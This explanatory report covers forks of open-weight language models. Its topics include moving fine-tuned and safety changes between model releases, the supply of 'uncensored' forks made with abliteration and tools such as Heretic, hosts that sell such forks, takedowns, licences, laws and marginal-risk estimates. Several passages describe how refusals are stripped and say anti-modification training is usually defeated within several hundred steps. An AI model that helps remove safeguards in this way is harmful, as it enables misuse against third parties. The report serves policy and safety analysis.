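To find out when the method fails, the same researchers took five snapshots from the training of OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion weights, and treated them as successive releases. They fine-tuned each snapshot on maths problems, then swapped the resulting weight differences between snapshots. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on school maths before fine-tuning and 75.5% after it. With the difference from the snapshot just before it, the last snapshot scored 77.1%, slightly better than with its own fine-tuning. With the difference from the second snapshot, it scored 17.3%.

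Between the second and the last snapshots, OLMo 2's developers started a new stage of training on different data, and the weights drifted too far apart for the old change to work. But fine-tuning the 17.3% model on the same maths problems raised its score to 78.7%, so an old change can be a good starting point for new training even when it fails by itself. Ines would still have to do the training and the tests.

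The subtraction and addition also require both models to have the same number of weights in the same arrangement. Most of Heron 3's 30 billion weights have no counterpart in Heron. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a method that first realigns the weights of the two versions, which can help because two networks may do the same job with their parts in a different order. If one version has more layers, the paper suggests removing some of them or repeating the last block of the smaller model. It also calls for continued checks on the results, so Ines would still need to run the tests after a successful transfer.

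#### Does it work for added safeguards?

The Llama and OLMo scores above measure ability, not refusals. The evidence on safeguards is encouraging but comes from easier cases than a new release.

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) built a reusable safety adapter for each of five models from the Qwen, GLM and Llama families. They then fine-tuned the models for four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news articles. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Attaching the adapters lowered that rate by 11.5 points and barely changed the models' accuracy on the tasks. The reduction ranged from 26 points for a small Qwen model to under 3 for a Llama model. Wang and colleagues also had to readjust the adapter's strength for each task, using a few examples.

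This could help a firm that fine-tunes Heron on its own documents and wants to restore the refusals lost in the process. But the researchers tested each adapter only on fine-tunes of the release it was made for, so the results don't show that Ines could move her safeguard to Heron 2.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports a transfer of safety changes between the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. Each model became safer with the change extracted from the other, without a significant loss of ability, and the smaller model did better with the larger one's change than with its own. The transfer was possible because both models pass lists of numbers of the same length from layer to layer. None of the models the researchers first chose matched in this way. The two Qwen models also belong to the same generation, so they may have more in common than an old release and its successor.

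A fork's safety also depends on whether a new change disturbs existing safeguards. *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum* (2024) describes taking a model with separate safety training and adding a change that makes its answers more like a medical expert's. Across the strengths tested for this change, the model's accuracy on medical preferences varied by 0.81 and its accuracy on safety preferences by only 0.11. So two people's changes can sometimes coexist in one model, as they routinely do in software.

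### Raffel's proposal

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023) that a large community should keep improving a shared model instead of replacing it. He observed that developers almost never update a pre-trained model after release, so people use it unchanged until a better one is available. If Python had never been updated after its first release, it would lack many of its most widely used features and thousands of corrections.

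Raffel wanted to let contributors send small updates without copying the whole model, and to let maintainers merge updates from several people. He also proposed version numbers like those for software. A "patch" would alter only some weights without significantly harming performance, a "minor" release would keep most of the weights, and a "major" release could replace them all. From the version number, Ines could guess whether her old change would work on the new Heron.

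Testing is the hardest part of the plan. Programmers can often test whether a program gives the correct result. Raffel quotes Christian Kästner, who worked on the study of GitHub's hard forks, as saying that the challenge with models is to evaluate whether they are "acceptable", not "correct". This is especially difficult for safeguards, because people make forks when they disagree with the developer about which refusals are acceptable. A community that shared one model would have to settle that disagreement or split.

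#### Git-Theta

Raffel and his colleagues built Git-Theta to make part of the plan possible. Ordinary tools for tracking models store each version as one large file, so a change to a single weight takes as much space as a change to all of them. Git-Theta extends Git to divide a model into groups of weights, store only the groups that changed, and merge two people's versions, for example by averaging them.

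Kandpal and colleagues tested Git-Theta on six successive versions of a language model with three billion weights. When the change was a small adapter, Git-Theta needed 0.27 gigabytes and the standard tool, Git LFS, needed 11.4. When training had changed every weight, Git-Theta still needed over 10. They report totals of 41.5 gigabytes for Git-Theta and 57.0 for Git LFS, but six versions at 11.4 gigabytes come to 68.4, so the saving may be larger than they state. Git-Theta took over 14 minutes to record the first version, while Git LFS took about two and a half.

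Git-Theta can list the groups of weights that differ between two versions, but it can't show how the difference affects the model's answers. It therefore makes changes easier to store and combine, but not much easier to review.

The research has continued, and Nikhil Kandpal, who led the work on Git-Theta, also worked on the Llama transfer experiments. But the large community Raffel hoped for had not appeared on Hugging Face by the end of 2024.

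### Who maintains a model after release?

Choksi and colleagues collected data on 1.12 million models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% had received any comments or proposed changes. Where there was activity, it lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Outsiders mostly proposed changes to the documentation, since they can do little to improve weights that someone else has finished training.

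Popular software projects tend to outlast obscure ones, but the models with the largest communities lost activity fastest. The researchers compare this to a software community suffering "a hostile fork occurring every 50 days". People had moved on to newer models but stayed on Hugging Face, where there were far more comments at the end of the period than at the beginning. For example, users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, gathered briefly around each new release and then went to the next.

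These figures understate how much contact there is because they leave out conversations about models on Discord and Reddit. Hugging Face (2026) reports that communities devoted to a particular language or subject often keep using and adapting models for a long time. One exception in Choksi and colleagues' data is Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity, to which outsiders have made substantial technical contributions. Grassroots groups can also build models, and *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) names EleutherAI, BigScience and BigCode as examples. But those groups had a shared project from the start, whereas a fork usually has one maker.

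Successful software forks often took developers from the original project, but an open-weight model has hardly any outside developers who could move to a fork. A model fork may have loyal users, but they are unlikely to take over maintaining it when the fork's creator stops.

### What happens to licences and documentation?

Since users can't read a fork's weights, they depend on its maker's description. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied how these descriptions change from parent to derivative. They collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the links uploaders had declared. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. Some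 other families reached nearly 40 generations.

The researchers compared models by their listed licences, languages, tasks and other labels. On average, two fine-tunes of the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent. If makers changed labels at random, each fine-tune would usually be closer to the parent than to the other fine-tune, so makers must tend to change the same labels in the same direction. This finding applies only to labels, not to the models' weights or behaviour.

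In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the derivative had a different licence from its parent, usually a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the licences that most often replaced it, contain no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues note that a change like this may break the original licence's terms. A company that relies on the new licence could be taking a legal risk.

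The pages describing derivatives were also about half as long as those describing their parent models, and about 30% contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". Some of this is harmless, because a quantised copy needs little explanation beyond a link to the original. The study does not include forks whose makers declared no parent.

Names and version numbers don't supply a model's missing history. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash et al., 2024) examined 52,227 releases and found ambiguous names and inaccessible training documentation. Merged models can be even harder to trace because they combine the histories of several models. The maker of OrangeMix, a popular merged image generator that Choksi and colleagues describe, warns on its page that many of the models merged into it derive from a leaked model. One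 user asked whether commercial use was allowed after finding contradictory answers on different sites.

### How easily can users switch?

Switching software can take a lot of work. Choksi and colleagues cite a finding that moving a website to a new framework, the code it is built on, can take at least as long as the time spent using the old one. But to replace Heron with a fork that has the same structure, the programmer of the story-writing application may only have to change the name of the file it downloads. Incompatibilities like LibreSSL's are rare, and the fork has most of Heron's ability from the start.

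Returning to the original is just as easy, so a fork's makers have trouble keeping users. The story application's programmer could go back to Heron in an afternoon, or move to Heron 2 on the day it comes out. Forks therefore do best when their makers can produce a new version quickly.

Businesses have more to redo when they switch models, because they may have written instructions for one model and tested its answers carefully. A bank that adopted a safer fork of Heron would have to repeat those tests without being able to read what the fork changed. Someone who wants help with a crime novel can try an uncensored fork on a few scenes and delete it if the writing is bad. People who want fewer refusals therefore benefit most from easy switching, while doubts about a fork's origin and future matter most to people who want more refusals.

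## Who decides which forks users come across?

Few users compare thousands of forks before choosing one. Repackagers determine which forks are easy to run, and model registry operators determine which ones users can install by name. Often a programmer has already picked the model, and the user never learns which one it is. Hosting companies could hide or delete forks they object to, but they seem to have removed few that lack safeguards.

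### What 10a Labs counted

10a Labs followed safeguard-removed forks from Hugging Face to the GitHub applications that use them. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and also collected everything from 15 makers they already knew to be prolific. They then had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 repositories they found:

| GPT-5's label | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
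| Repackaged copy of one | 8,164 |
| Merge | 547 |
| Dataset for removing safeguards | 178 |
| False positive | 5,367 |

An "original" here is a fork whose maker removed the safeguards, not an upstream release. GPT-5 rejected 30% of the candidates. Nobody checked its decisions, so it may have excluded real forks or kept ordinary models.

Repackagers made an average of 2.4 copies of each fork. One maker's 192 forks account for about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the other forks average about two.

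Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. The owner of the third-largest says he belongs to the team behind the largest, so the three accounts may be two groups. The collection method may exaggerate this concentration somewhat, because the researchers took everything from 15 big makers but found smaller ones only if their pages contained the words being searched for.

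The three accounts choose models differently. The largest takes requests from the public, and its request page has had about 3,000 discussions, so users have some say in what it converts. The second picked models whose descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". The third has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, only 364 of which were in the study, so a fork can become easy to run simply because an automated process converted it.

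The researchers narrowed 44,705 candidates on GitHub to the 1,643 applications described earlier. They classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious and labelled the rest "ambiguous". They had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous.

The collection has 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would be something else, such as chatbots.

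### Does easy installation explain which forks people use?

10a Labs argues that application developers use the forks that are easiest to install, and that the number of forks matters much less. Its main example is Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs models on the user's own computer. Ollama's registry lists models that are already in a suitable format, and users can install any of them with one command. Of the 1,643 applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

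Eric Hartford's Dolphin models run in 499 of the applications (30%). 10a Labs attributes this mainly to their place in Ollama's registry and, to a lesser extent, to his output of 1,566 repositories.

10a Labs also cites timing to support its conclusion that these applications increased as Ollama's registry matured, not as forks became more numerous. Programmers created about 30 of them a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic multiplied the supply of new forks in November.

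#### What the timing can show

Heretic cannot have caused growth that began before its release, but the timing is much weaker evidence that Ollama caused it. Ollama came out in 2023, and its registry already had Dolphin models well before the applications took off. 10a Labs gives no date or measurement for the registry's "maturation", so anything that improved gradually during 2025 would fit the timing equally well. For instance, AI coding assistants were making small programs of every kind easier to write, and the open-weight models that fit on a laptop were getting better.

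A comparison group would help to separate these causes. If applications that use *ordinary* models through Ollama also became five or six times as common over the same months, the growth would reflect a general enthusiasm for running AI at home, not a particular interest in forks. Similarly, if 43% of all programs that run models locally mention Ollama, the 43% figure isn't specific to forks. 10a Labs counted only applications with uncensored models, so it can't make either comparison.

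The dates are imprecise too. A programmer might have created a chatbot in 2024 and added Dolphin in 2026, but the study would record the application under 2024. People also delete abandoned projects, so the study undercounts projects from earlier months. The data end in early March 2026, about four months after Heretic's surge began. If developers need half a year to notice new forks and build something with them, any effect of the larger supply would appear only after the data end.

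#### A comparison between two makers

Comparing copies with applications in the same data gives better evidence than the timing. The maker with about 1,800 repackaged copies produced 22% of all the copies, but its models run in only 109 applications, or 7%. Dolphin runs in more than four times as many. Having many copies on Hugging Face is evidently not enough to attract developers.

However, those 109 applications have 4,264 GitHub stars, 37% of the total for all 1,643. They average about 39 stars each, compared with seven overall. 10a Labs notes that this maker's models are particularly common in Chinese-language chat applications. Dolphin may lead because many people writing small weekend projects took the first uncensored model that Ollama offered, while the developers of more popular applications looked further.

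Dolphin had other advantages besides the registry. It came out in 2023, before nearly every other fork in the study, and many programmers knew its name. The researchers found some of the applications by searching for the names of 59 models, which would favour well-known ones.

Easy installation probably still explains much of Dolphin's adoption, just as being the default in Linux distributions explained much of X.Org's. But the study can't show how many fewer applications would have used Dolphin if Ollama had left it out.

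### How defaults favour originals and a few famous forks

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, releases Heron 2. A registry will probably list it under the plain name "Heron 2", already quantised. Someone who has read about the model types that name and by default gets Alder's version, with its safeguards. To get Mara's fork, they have to know that it exists and what she called it, and they may have to wait for a repackager to convert it.

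By default, Hugging Face sorts models by how much recent attention they have had, so popular pages get more visitors and become more popular still. This favours Alder when people search for "Heron". People who search for "uncensored" won't see Alder's page at all, and the sorting then favours whichever forks are already well known. A newcomer like Mara starts near the bottom in both searches.

Hugging Face forbids cheating in these rankings, including offering rewards for likes, according to the policy text in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The company can also alter the rankings itself. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* lists "unranking" among the measures in Hugging Face's content policy, which presumably means making a repository less prominent without deleting it. A milder measure for sensitive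 material is a tag that makes Hugging Face warn visitors before they open the page. Anyone with a link, and any application that already downloads the fork, could still get it after unranking, so unranking would mainly affect people who browse.

Many users never browse a list of models, because the programmer of the application they use has already chosen the model, perhaps by copying a line from Ollama's catalogue. 10a Labs found 110 applications connected to Telegram, a messaging service where a chatbot looks like any other contact.

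### The companies that sell modified models

A hosting company can make a fork as easy to use as a mainstream chatbot, because customers don't need a powerful computer or any knowledge of file formats. Venice.ai sells forks alongside mainstream closed models, so a programmer who already uses a closed model through Venice can switch to a fork by changing the model name.

In its announcement, Venice reported that the fork it commissioned from Hartford refuses only 2.2% of requests. The company also offers a version of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash made with Heretic, and image generators for sexual content. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use Venice's service or its Dolphin model, including coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals.

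Abliteration.ai targets businesses. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, addresses security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors, among others. The service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a company can switch an existing program to it with little work. In autumn 2026 its newest offering was a version of GLM-5.3.

The company's slogan is "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't." Its moderation layer, the "Policy Gateway", also lets customers audit how their staff use the model. A content moderation team might allow the model to write examples of hate speech for training a detector but forbid everything else that an ordinary model would refuse, though customers can also choose to forbid very little.

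By default, the company keeps no record of customers' requests. This appeals to firms with confidential data, but it also makes misuse harder to trace. SC Media reports that the company was working on ways to prevent violence but had not introduced robust identity checks, so attackers can sign up too. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared models with their safeguards removed to "sociopaths" and expected people to use them for harm.

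Hosting companies have more control over their customers than the maker of a downloadable fork has over its users. A host can suspend an account or add a filter overnight. Hosts also depend on payment companies, as Civitai did.

### What do hosts forbid?

Hugging Face has no general ban on forks without safeguards. Its content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", or that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Under these rules, the maker's intent matters a great deal. If Mara removes Heron's refusals so that it can write darker fiction, the modified model might also write malware, but she did not design it for that.

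The rule could be read more strictly, as covering any model able to produce malware. A capable fork that refuses nothing will generate malicious code when asked, but so will many upstream releases if the user words the request cleverly. Under that reading, the site might have to remove much of what it hosts.

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasizes consent, both to what users see and to how other people's identities appear. This gives the company a clear reason to remove a model of a real person made without her permission, but less reason to remove a general-purpose chatbot that will discuss anything. The company could still act against such a chatbot, because the policy includes a clause that ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content* describes as giving Hugging Face broad discretion to moderate.

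GitHub also judges by purpose. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as running servers that control hacked computers. But it allows "dual-use" material, which has harmful and legitimate uses, and it supports publishing research on malware and security flaws. A tool like Heretic fits fairly comfortably within those rules because removing a model's refusals does not attack anyone's computer.

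### What have they removed?

In the clearest recent case, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker reported that the same account still had another GLM-5.3 model with its refusals removed. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and its maker claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

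Other accounts were still offering models advertised for attacks. The makers of one claimed that they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. That model seems to break the policy at least as clearly as the one Hugging Face had removed. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

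One explanation is that Hugging Face responds to complaints rather than searching systematically. It hosts millions of repositories, too many to examine each by hand. Its record on image models is consistent with this explanation. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that the company was still hosting many deepfake tools in June 2026, despite its removals the year before. Moon reports that the non-profit AI Forensics found that only 3% of the web applications it audited on the site moderated their output.

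An automatic search for words such as "uncensored" or "cyberattack" would be easy to run, but fork makers could avoid it by choosing blander names. Blander names would make the forks harder for users to find, which might reduce casual use even if every file stayed online. They would also make the forks harder for researchers to count.

Specialists are divided about the right policy. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the method behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called the models "certainly problematic".

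#### Has Nvidia's purchase changed anything?

In 2026 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The October removal came soon afterwards, and some users wondered whether Nvidia was responsible. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports that the model had violated the existing content policy, and that the security publication Hive Security found no evidence of a link to Nvidia. The version of the policy that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 was dated April 2025, well before the deal.

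Nvidia has promised that developers will still be able to upload and download models, and that the site will support competitors' chips. Some bloggers still fear that Nvidia will rank its own products higher in search results, and others have urged people to save copies of their favourite models. None of them has shown that Nvidia has favoured its own products, but a change in ranking would be harder for outsiders to notice than a deletion because the models would all still be there.

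### What happened to the copies after a removal?

10a Labs argues that removing a fork from its maker's page hardly affects its availability, because copies survive on other accounts and in other registries. Something close to a test of this occurred after the researchers finished collecting data, when the second-largest repackager's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. That account had made 936 copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs does not report who removed the profile and models.

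10a Labs says the 936 models persist as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many still had another copy. Without the vanished account's copies, the average falls from 2.4 copies per fork to 2.1, so most popular forks were probably still easy to get. The average is a weaker guide to obscure forks, because some forks have dozens of copies and others may have had only the one that vanished. Even then, the fork itself could still be on its maker's page, and someone else could convert it again.

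10a Labs calls the repackagers the narrowest point in the supply and argues that changes at a few accounts would affect more of the available copies than similar action against makers. The counts support this, but the effect would be temporary. Repackaging is largely automated and needs little specialist skill, so other people could take over if the biggest accounts closed. Users would lose some convenience in the meantime, including the largest account's request page.

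Copies can also move to a different site. 404 Media described volunteers who saved Civitai's deepfake models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. But a re-uploaded fork loses its old page's downloads, likes and incoming links, so it starts low in the rankings. Any application set to fetch the old file also stops working for new users until its programmer changes the address. Removal can therefore reduce how many people come across a fork without making it unavailable.

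None of these sources reports what happened to the GLM-5.3 model after Hugging Face removed it in October. Its users could find similar models on the same site, so few would have needed a copy of it.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes Heretic, a tool for modifying models, told NPR that he was working to keep it available if sites like Hugging Face begin taking down modified models, according to WXXI News. If it stays available, users can make their own forks from the upstream release, though this would mainly help the few who are willing to run such a tool, since many users install whatever a registry offers.

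### What do licences allow?

Much depends on the licence the upstream developer chose. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, only requires people who republish a model to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed. Neither requires a fork to keep the original's safeguards.

Meta's terms are stricter. The acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to intentionally remove safety measures or help others do so, and Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms. The rule does not cover people using older Llama models under earlier policies. Llama was still the most common base among the Western models in the 10a Labs study, at 52% of those identified, so Meta's terms have not stopped people from making forks.

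A licence works only if its owner enforces it. Meta could ask Hugging Face to take down a fork, or sue its maker, but suing hundreds of hobbyists in different countries would be expensive and unpopular. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a computer, not a person, calculated them. Licences matter more to companies such as Venice, which have money and customers to lose.

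### When does European law treat a modifier as a provider?

The European Union's AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if, as a rough test, the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

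For a language model, a common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations. If Alder trained Heron's 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If Mara fine-tunes Heron on 10 million tokens, she uses about 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup>. She would need to do 500,000 times as much training to reach the limit.

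Real forks are also far below the compute limit. Even Hermes 4 405B took only about 3% as many GPU-hours as gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model than the one Hermes started from. When the original model's compute is unknown, the guidelines use a fixed limit instead, but for a model like Heron that limit would still be tens of thousands of times the compute Mara used.

The test measures how much computing somebody used, regardless of what the change did. Mara can therefore remove nearly all of Heron's refusals and have no duties under this rule, while a company that trained Heron on enough Icelandic text could become a provider even if the refusals stayed the same. The test also spares volunteers who add safeguards, since they would struggle with the paperwork more than a large company would. An application that uses a fork may still fall under other parts of the Act, depending on its purpose.

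Rules based on a tool's purpose can cover much smaller modifications. Transformer reported in June 2026 that the UK had passed a law, not yet in force, against distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Distributing an image-generator add-on made for this purpose could break such a law, however little computing the add-on took to make.

### What would the American bills do?

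In April 2026, House lawmakers attended a demonstration of modified models by NCITE, a counterterrorism research group. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that the ease of getting such software was "frightening". The main proposals since then have focused on the companies that train large models.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a House draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months, but only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, which excludes hobbyists. Hugging Face's new owner earns far more than that, but hosting other people's models would not trigger these duties, which apply to developers that train frontier models.

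For three years, the House draft would also stop states from regulating how developers build AI systems, though states could still regulate how people use them. A state might not be able to forbid its residents to make a fork, but it could presumably still punish someone who used one for fraud.

A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the government blocked a model before anyone could download it, no one could fork it. Blocking a fork is harder, because its maker can publish it from another country within hours of the original's release.

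American law also has limited control over the supply of upstream models. 10a Labs found that Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and for 43% to 55% in each quarter from spring 2025 onwards. If the US government blocked an American company's model, people who make forks could start from a Chinese one instead, as many already do.

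## Does a fork need many users to matter?

A fork with its safeguards removed can do serious harm with very few users, because one determined person may be enough. A fork with added safeguards prevents harm only when someone uses it in place of a riskier model, which people who intend harm have no reason to do. Download counts are therefore a fair guide to a safer fork's benefit but a poor guide to an uncensored fork's harm.

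### A worked example

Suppose a million people use Heron, Alder's hypothetical chat model, and 100 of them intend harm. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

A chatbot can accidentally harm ordinary users, for instance by encouraging someone's suicidal thoughts or telling a parent the wrong dose of a medicine. If this happens to one ordinary user in 10,000 each year, there are about 100 cases. If each of the 100 people who intend harm has a 5% chance of causing it with Heron's help, that adds five more.

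Ines, the volunteer who forks Alder's work, then publishes a safer version of Heron that prevents 80% of cases among the people who use it. It wins 10% of the ordinary users and none of the 100. The harm it averts is

$$\text{cases averted} = \text{cases} \times \text{share who switch} \times \text{share prevented}$$

| Illustrative figures | Accidental harm | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| People concerned | 999,900 | 100 |
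| Cases a year with Heron | 100 | 5 |
| Share who switch to the safer fork | 10% | 0% |
| Share of cases it prevents among them | 80% | 80% |
| Cases averted | 8 | 0 |

If every ordinary user switched to the fork, it would prevent 80 accidents but no deliberate harm. Better safeguards wouldn't prevent deliberate harm either, because the people who cause it don't use them.

How much the eight cases matter depends on how bad each kind of harm is. If all cases are equally bad, Ines has averted 7.6% of the total harm. If one deliberate case is as bad as 100 accidents, she has averted 1.3%.

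Suppose Mara's uncensored fork has only 1,000 users, but 50 of them are among the 100 people who intend harm. If the fork raises each one's chance of success from 5% to 10%, it adds 2.5 deliberate cases a year. Counting each case as 100 accidents, that is over 30 times the harm Ines averts, even though Mara's fork has about a hundredth as many users.

This result depends heavily on how much a fork adds to what such people could already do. The example assumes that Mara's fork raises the chance from 5% to 10%. If it raised the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would add the equivalent of five accidents, fewer than Ines averts.

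### How much does a fork add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk: the extra risk from open-weight models compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. To estimate it, they ask researchers to

1. name the threat and the people who might carry it out,
2. describe the risk that exists without open-weight models,
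3. describe the existing defences,
4. give evidence of the extra risk,
5. consider how easily new defences could reduce it, and
6. state their assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show by itself that open-weight models add to it.

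They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers have had tools for this for years and defenders can use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. Someone can fine-tune an open-weight model to depict a specific person, and even a novice can then use the result more easily than Photoshop. This second risk comes largely from forks and add-ons, because the original model usually can't depict a private individual.

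The low rating for software flaws is from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had automated the search for such flaws with an open-weight model. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the rating may no longer hold. The two studies they cite, in which language models gave no significant help with biological attacks beyond what the internet already offered, may also be out of date. Casper and colleagues report that by 2025 developers of closed models were saying their systems were approaching critical risk thresholds, and that open-weight models were only 6 to 12 months behind. The objection that the information is available elsewhere is still strong for a small model that repeats what is in an encyclopedia, but weaker for a large one that can correct a user's mistakes.

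#### What should a fork be compared with?

A fork's marginal risk also depends on the upstream release, whose safeguards sometimes fail. In Sokhansanj's test, unmodified models complied with about a fifth of the unsafe requests, and clever wording can raise that share. If 30 of the 50 people in the example could have gotten help from Heron anyway, Mara's fork would add one deliberate case instead of 2.5.

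A fork's effect also depends on what other forks are available. If ten similar ones already exist, another adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse. Assessing forks one at a time makes every one after the first few look harmless, even if together they have made misuse much easier.

Tse and colleagues describe the same problem with successive upstream releases, where small increases in risk can compound even though each release looks acceptable. If each of ten releases made attackers 5% more effective (another invented figure), the total increase would be 63%. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

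The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing alternatives. There is less agreement about how large that risk is. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add.

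### Casual misuse and legitimate use

The worked example divides people into ordinary users and determined attackers, but many fall in between. A teenager might make a fake nude picture of a classmate if an app had that feature, but never search for a model that could do it.

This kind of misuse does grow with a fork's reach. Tse and colleagues point out that a more capable group can remove the safeguards once and publish the result, so people with few skills don't have to do it themselves. An uncensored fork is therefore more dangerous in a popular application than on an obscure page.

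Safer forks can also prevent casual misuse. Suppose 10,000 of Heron's ordinary users might misuse it on impulse and 2% of them do, making 200 cases. If Ines's fork reaches a tenth of these people through an application and stops half of their attempts, it prevents ten cases, slightly more than the eight accidents it prevents. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative, but they show why an application's default model matters.

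Determined attackers may even pose more risk with less popular forks. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. Few people can run forks of the largest models, but those who can have more resources and get a more capable model.

In the example, 950 of the 1,000 people who use Mara's fork mean no harm. Kapoor and colleagues say one benefit of open-weight models is that people other than the developer can decide what a model may generate. They mention researchers who used models without safety filters to simulate online behavior, including toxic remarks. Security testers and novelists have similar reasons for using such models.

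The asymmetry argument leaves out these benefits, so it can't settle whether Mara should publish her fork. The marginal-risk framework can't settle this either, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and covers only risks that people have already thought of.

### Can anyone keep track of the forks?

If a fork with few users can matter, a list of the most downloaded forks is not enough. Someone would also have to find the obscure ones, work out where they came from and test what they do. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of which concern this work.

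A fork's ancestry is hard to establish when its maker doesn't declare it. Researchers can sometimes infer from the weights alone that one model descends from another, and comparing two models takes little compute. But covering all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive every day. Existing methods also don't handle merges of several models, and they need to be more robust against makers who hide a model's origin.

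A developer could instead watermark the weights with a hidden pattern that identifies the model. Ordinary changes such as quantisation, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Many forks go through at least two of these steps before anyone uses them, so a watermark would have to survive a series of changes.

Testing what the forks do is also a large job. Sending Sokhansanj's 50 requests to each of the roughly 12,000 model repositories that 10a Labs counted would produce about 600,000 answers to grade. Casper and colleagues say that hosts already struggle to find the models that break their rules. Even a complete catalogue would not show what people do with a fork offline. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of comparable hosted models to infer how people might be misusing the downloaded ones.

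#### Do developers test for modification?

Developers could estimate before a release what a fork of their model might be able to do. Casper and colleagues looked at what developers had reported about the ten most downloaded language-model families of 2025, taking one from each organisation:

| Safety measure | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
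| Tests of what a modified version could do | 1 of 10 |
| Training that resists modification | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Methods for tracing derivatives | 0 of 10 |

Of the ten families, only OpenAI's gpt-oss had tests of modified versions. Developers may have taken measures they didn't mention, and some of the six descriptions of training data are only a few sentences long. Still, an outsider who wants to know how dangerous a fork of one of the other nine could become has to run the tests themselves.

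Such tests are hard to do well. Most research on resistance to modification considers only fine-tuning, not other changes such as merging. Researchers who invent protective training methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of protection, they usually defeat it within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

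### Where could protective effort go?

A volunteer or a funder who wants to reduce harm from open-weight models has several options besides making a safer fork:

| Place to act | Whom it reaches | Accidental harm | Determined misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
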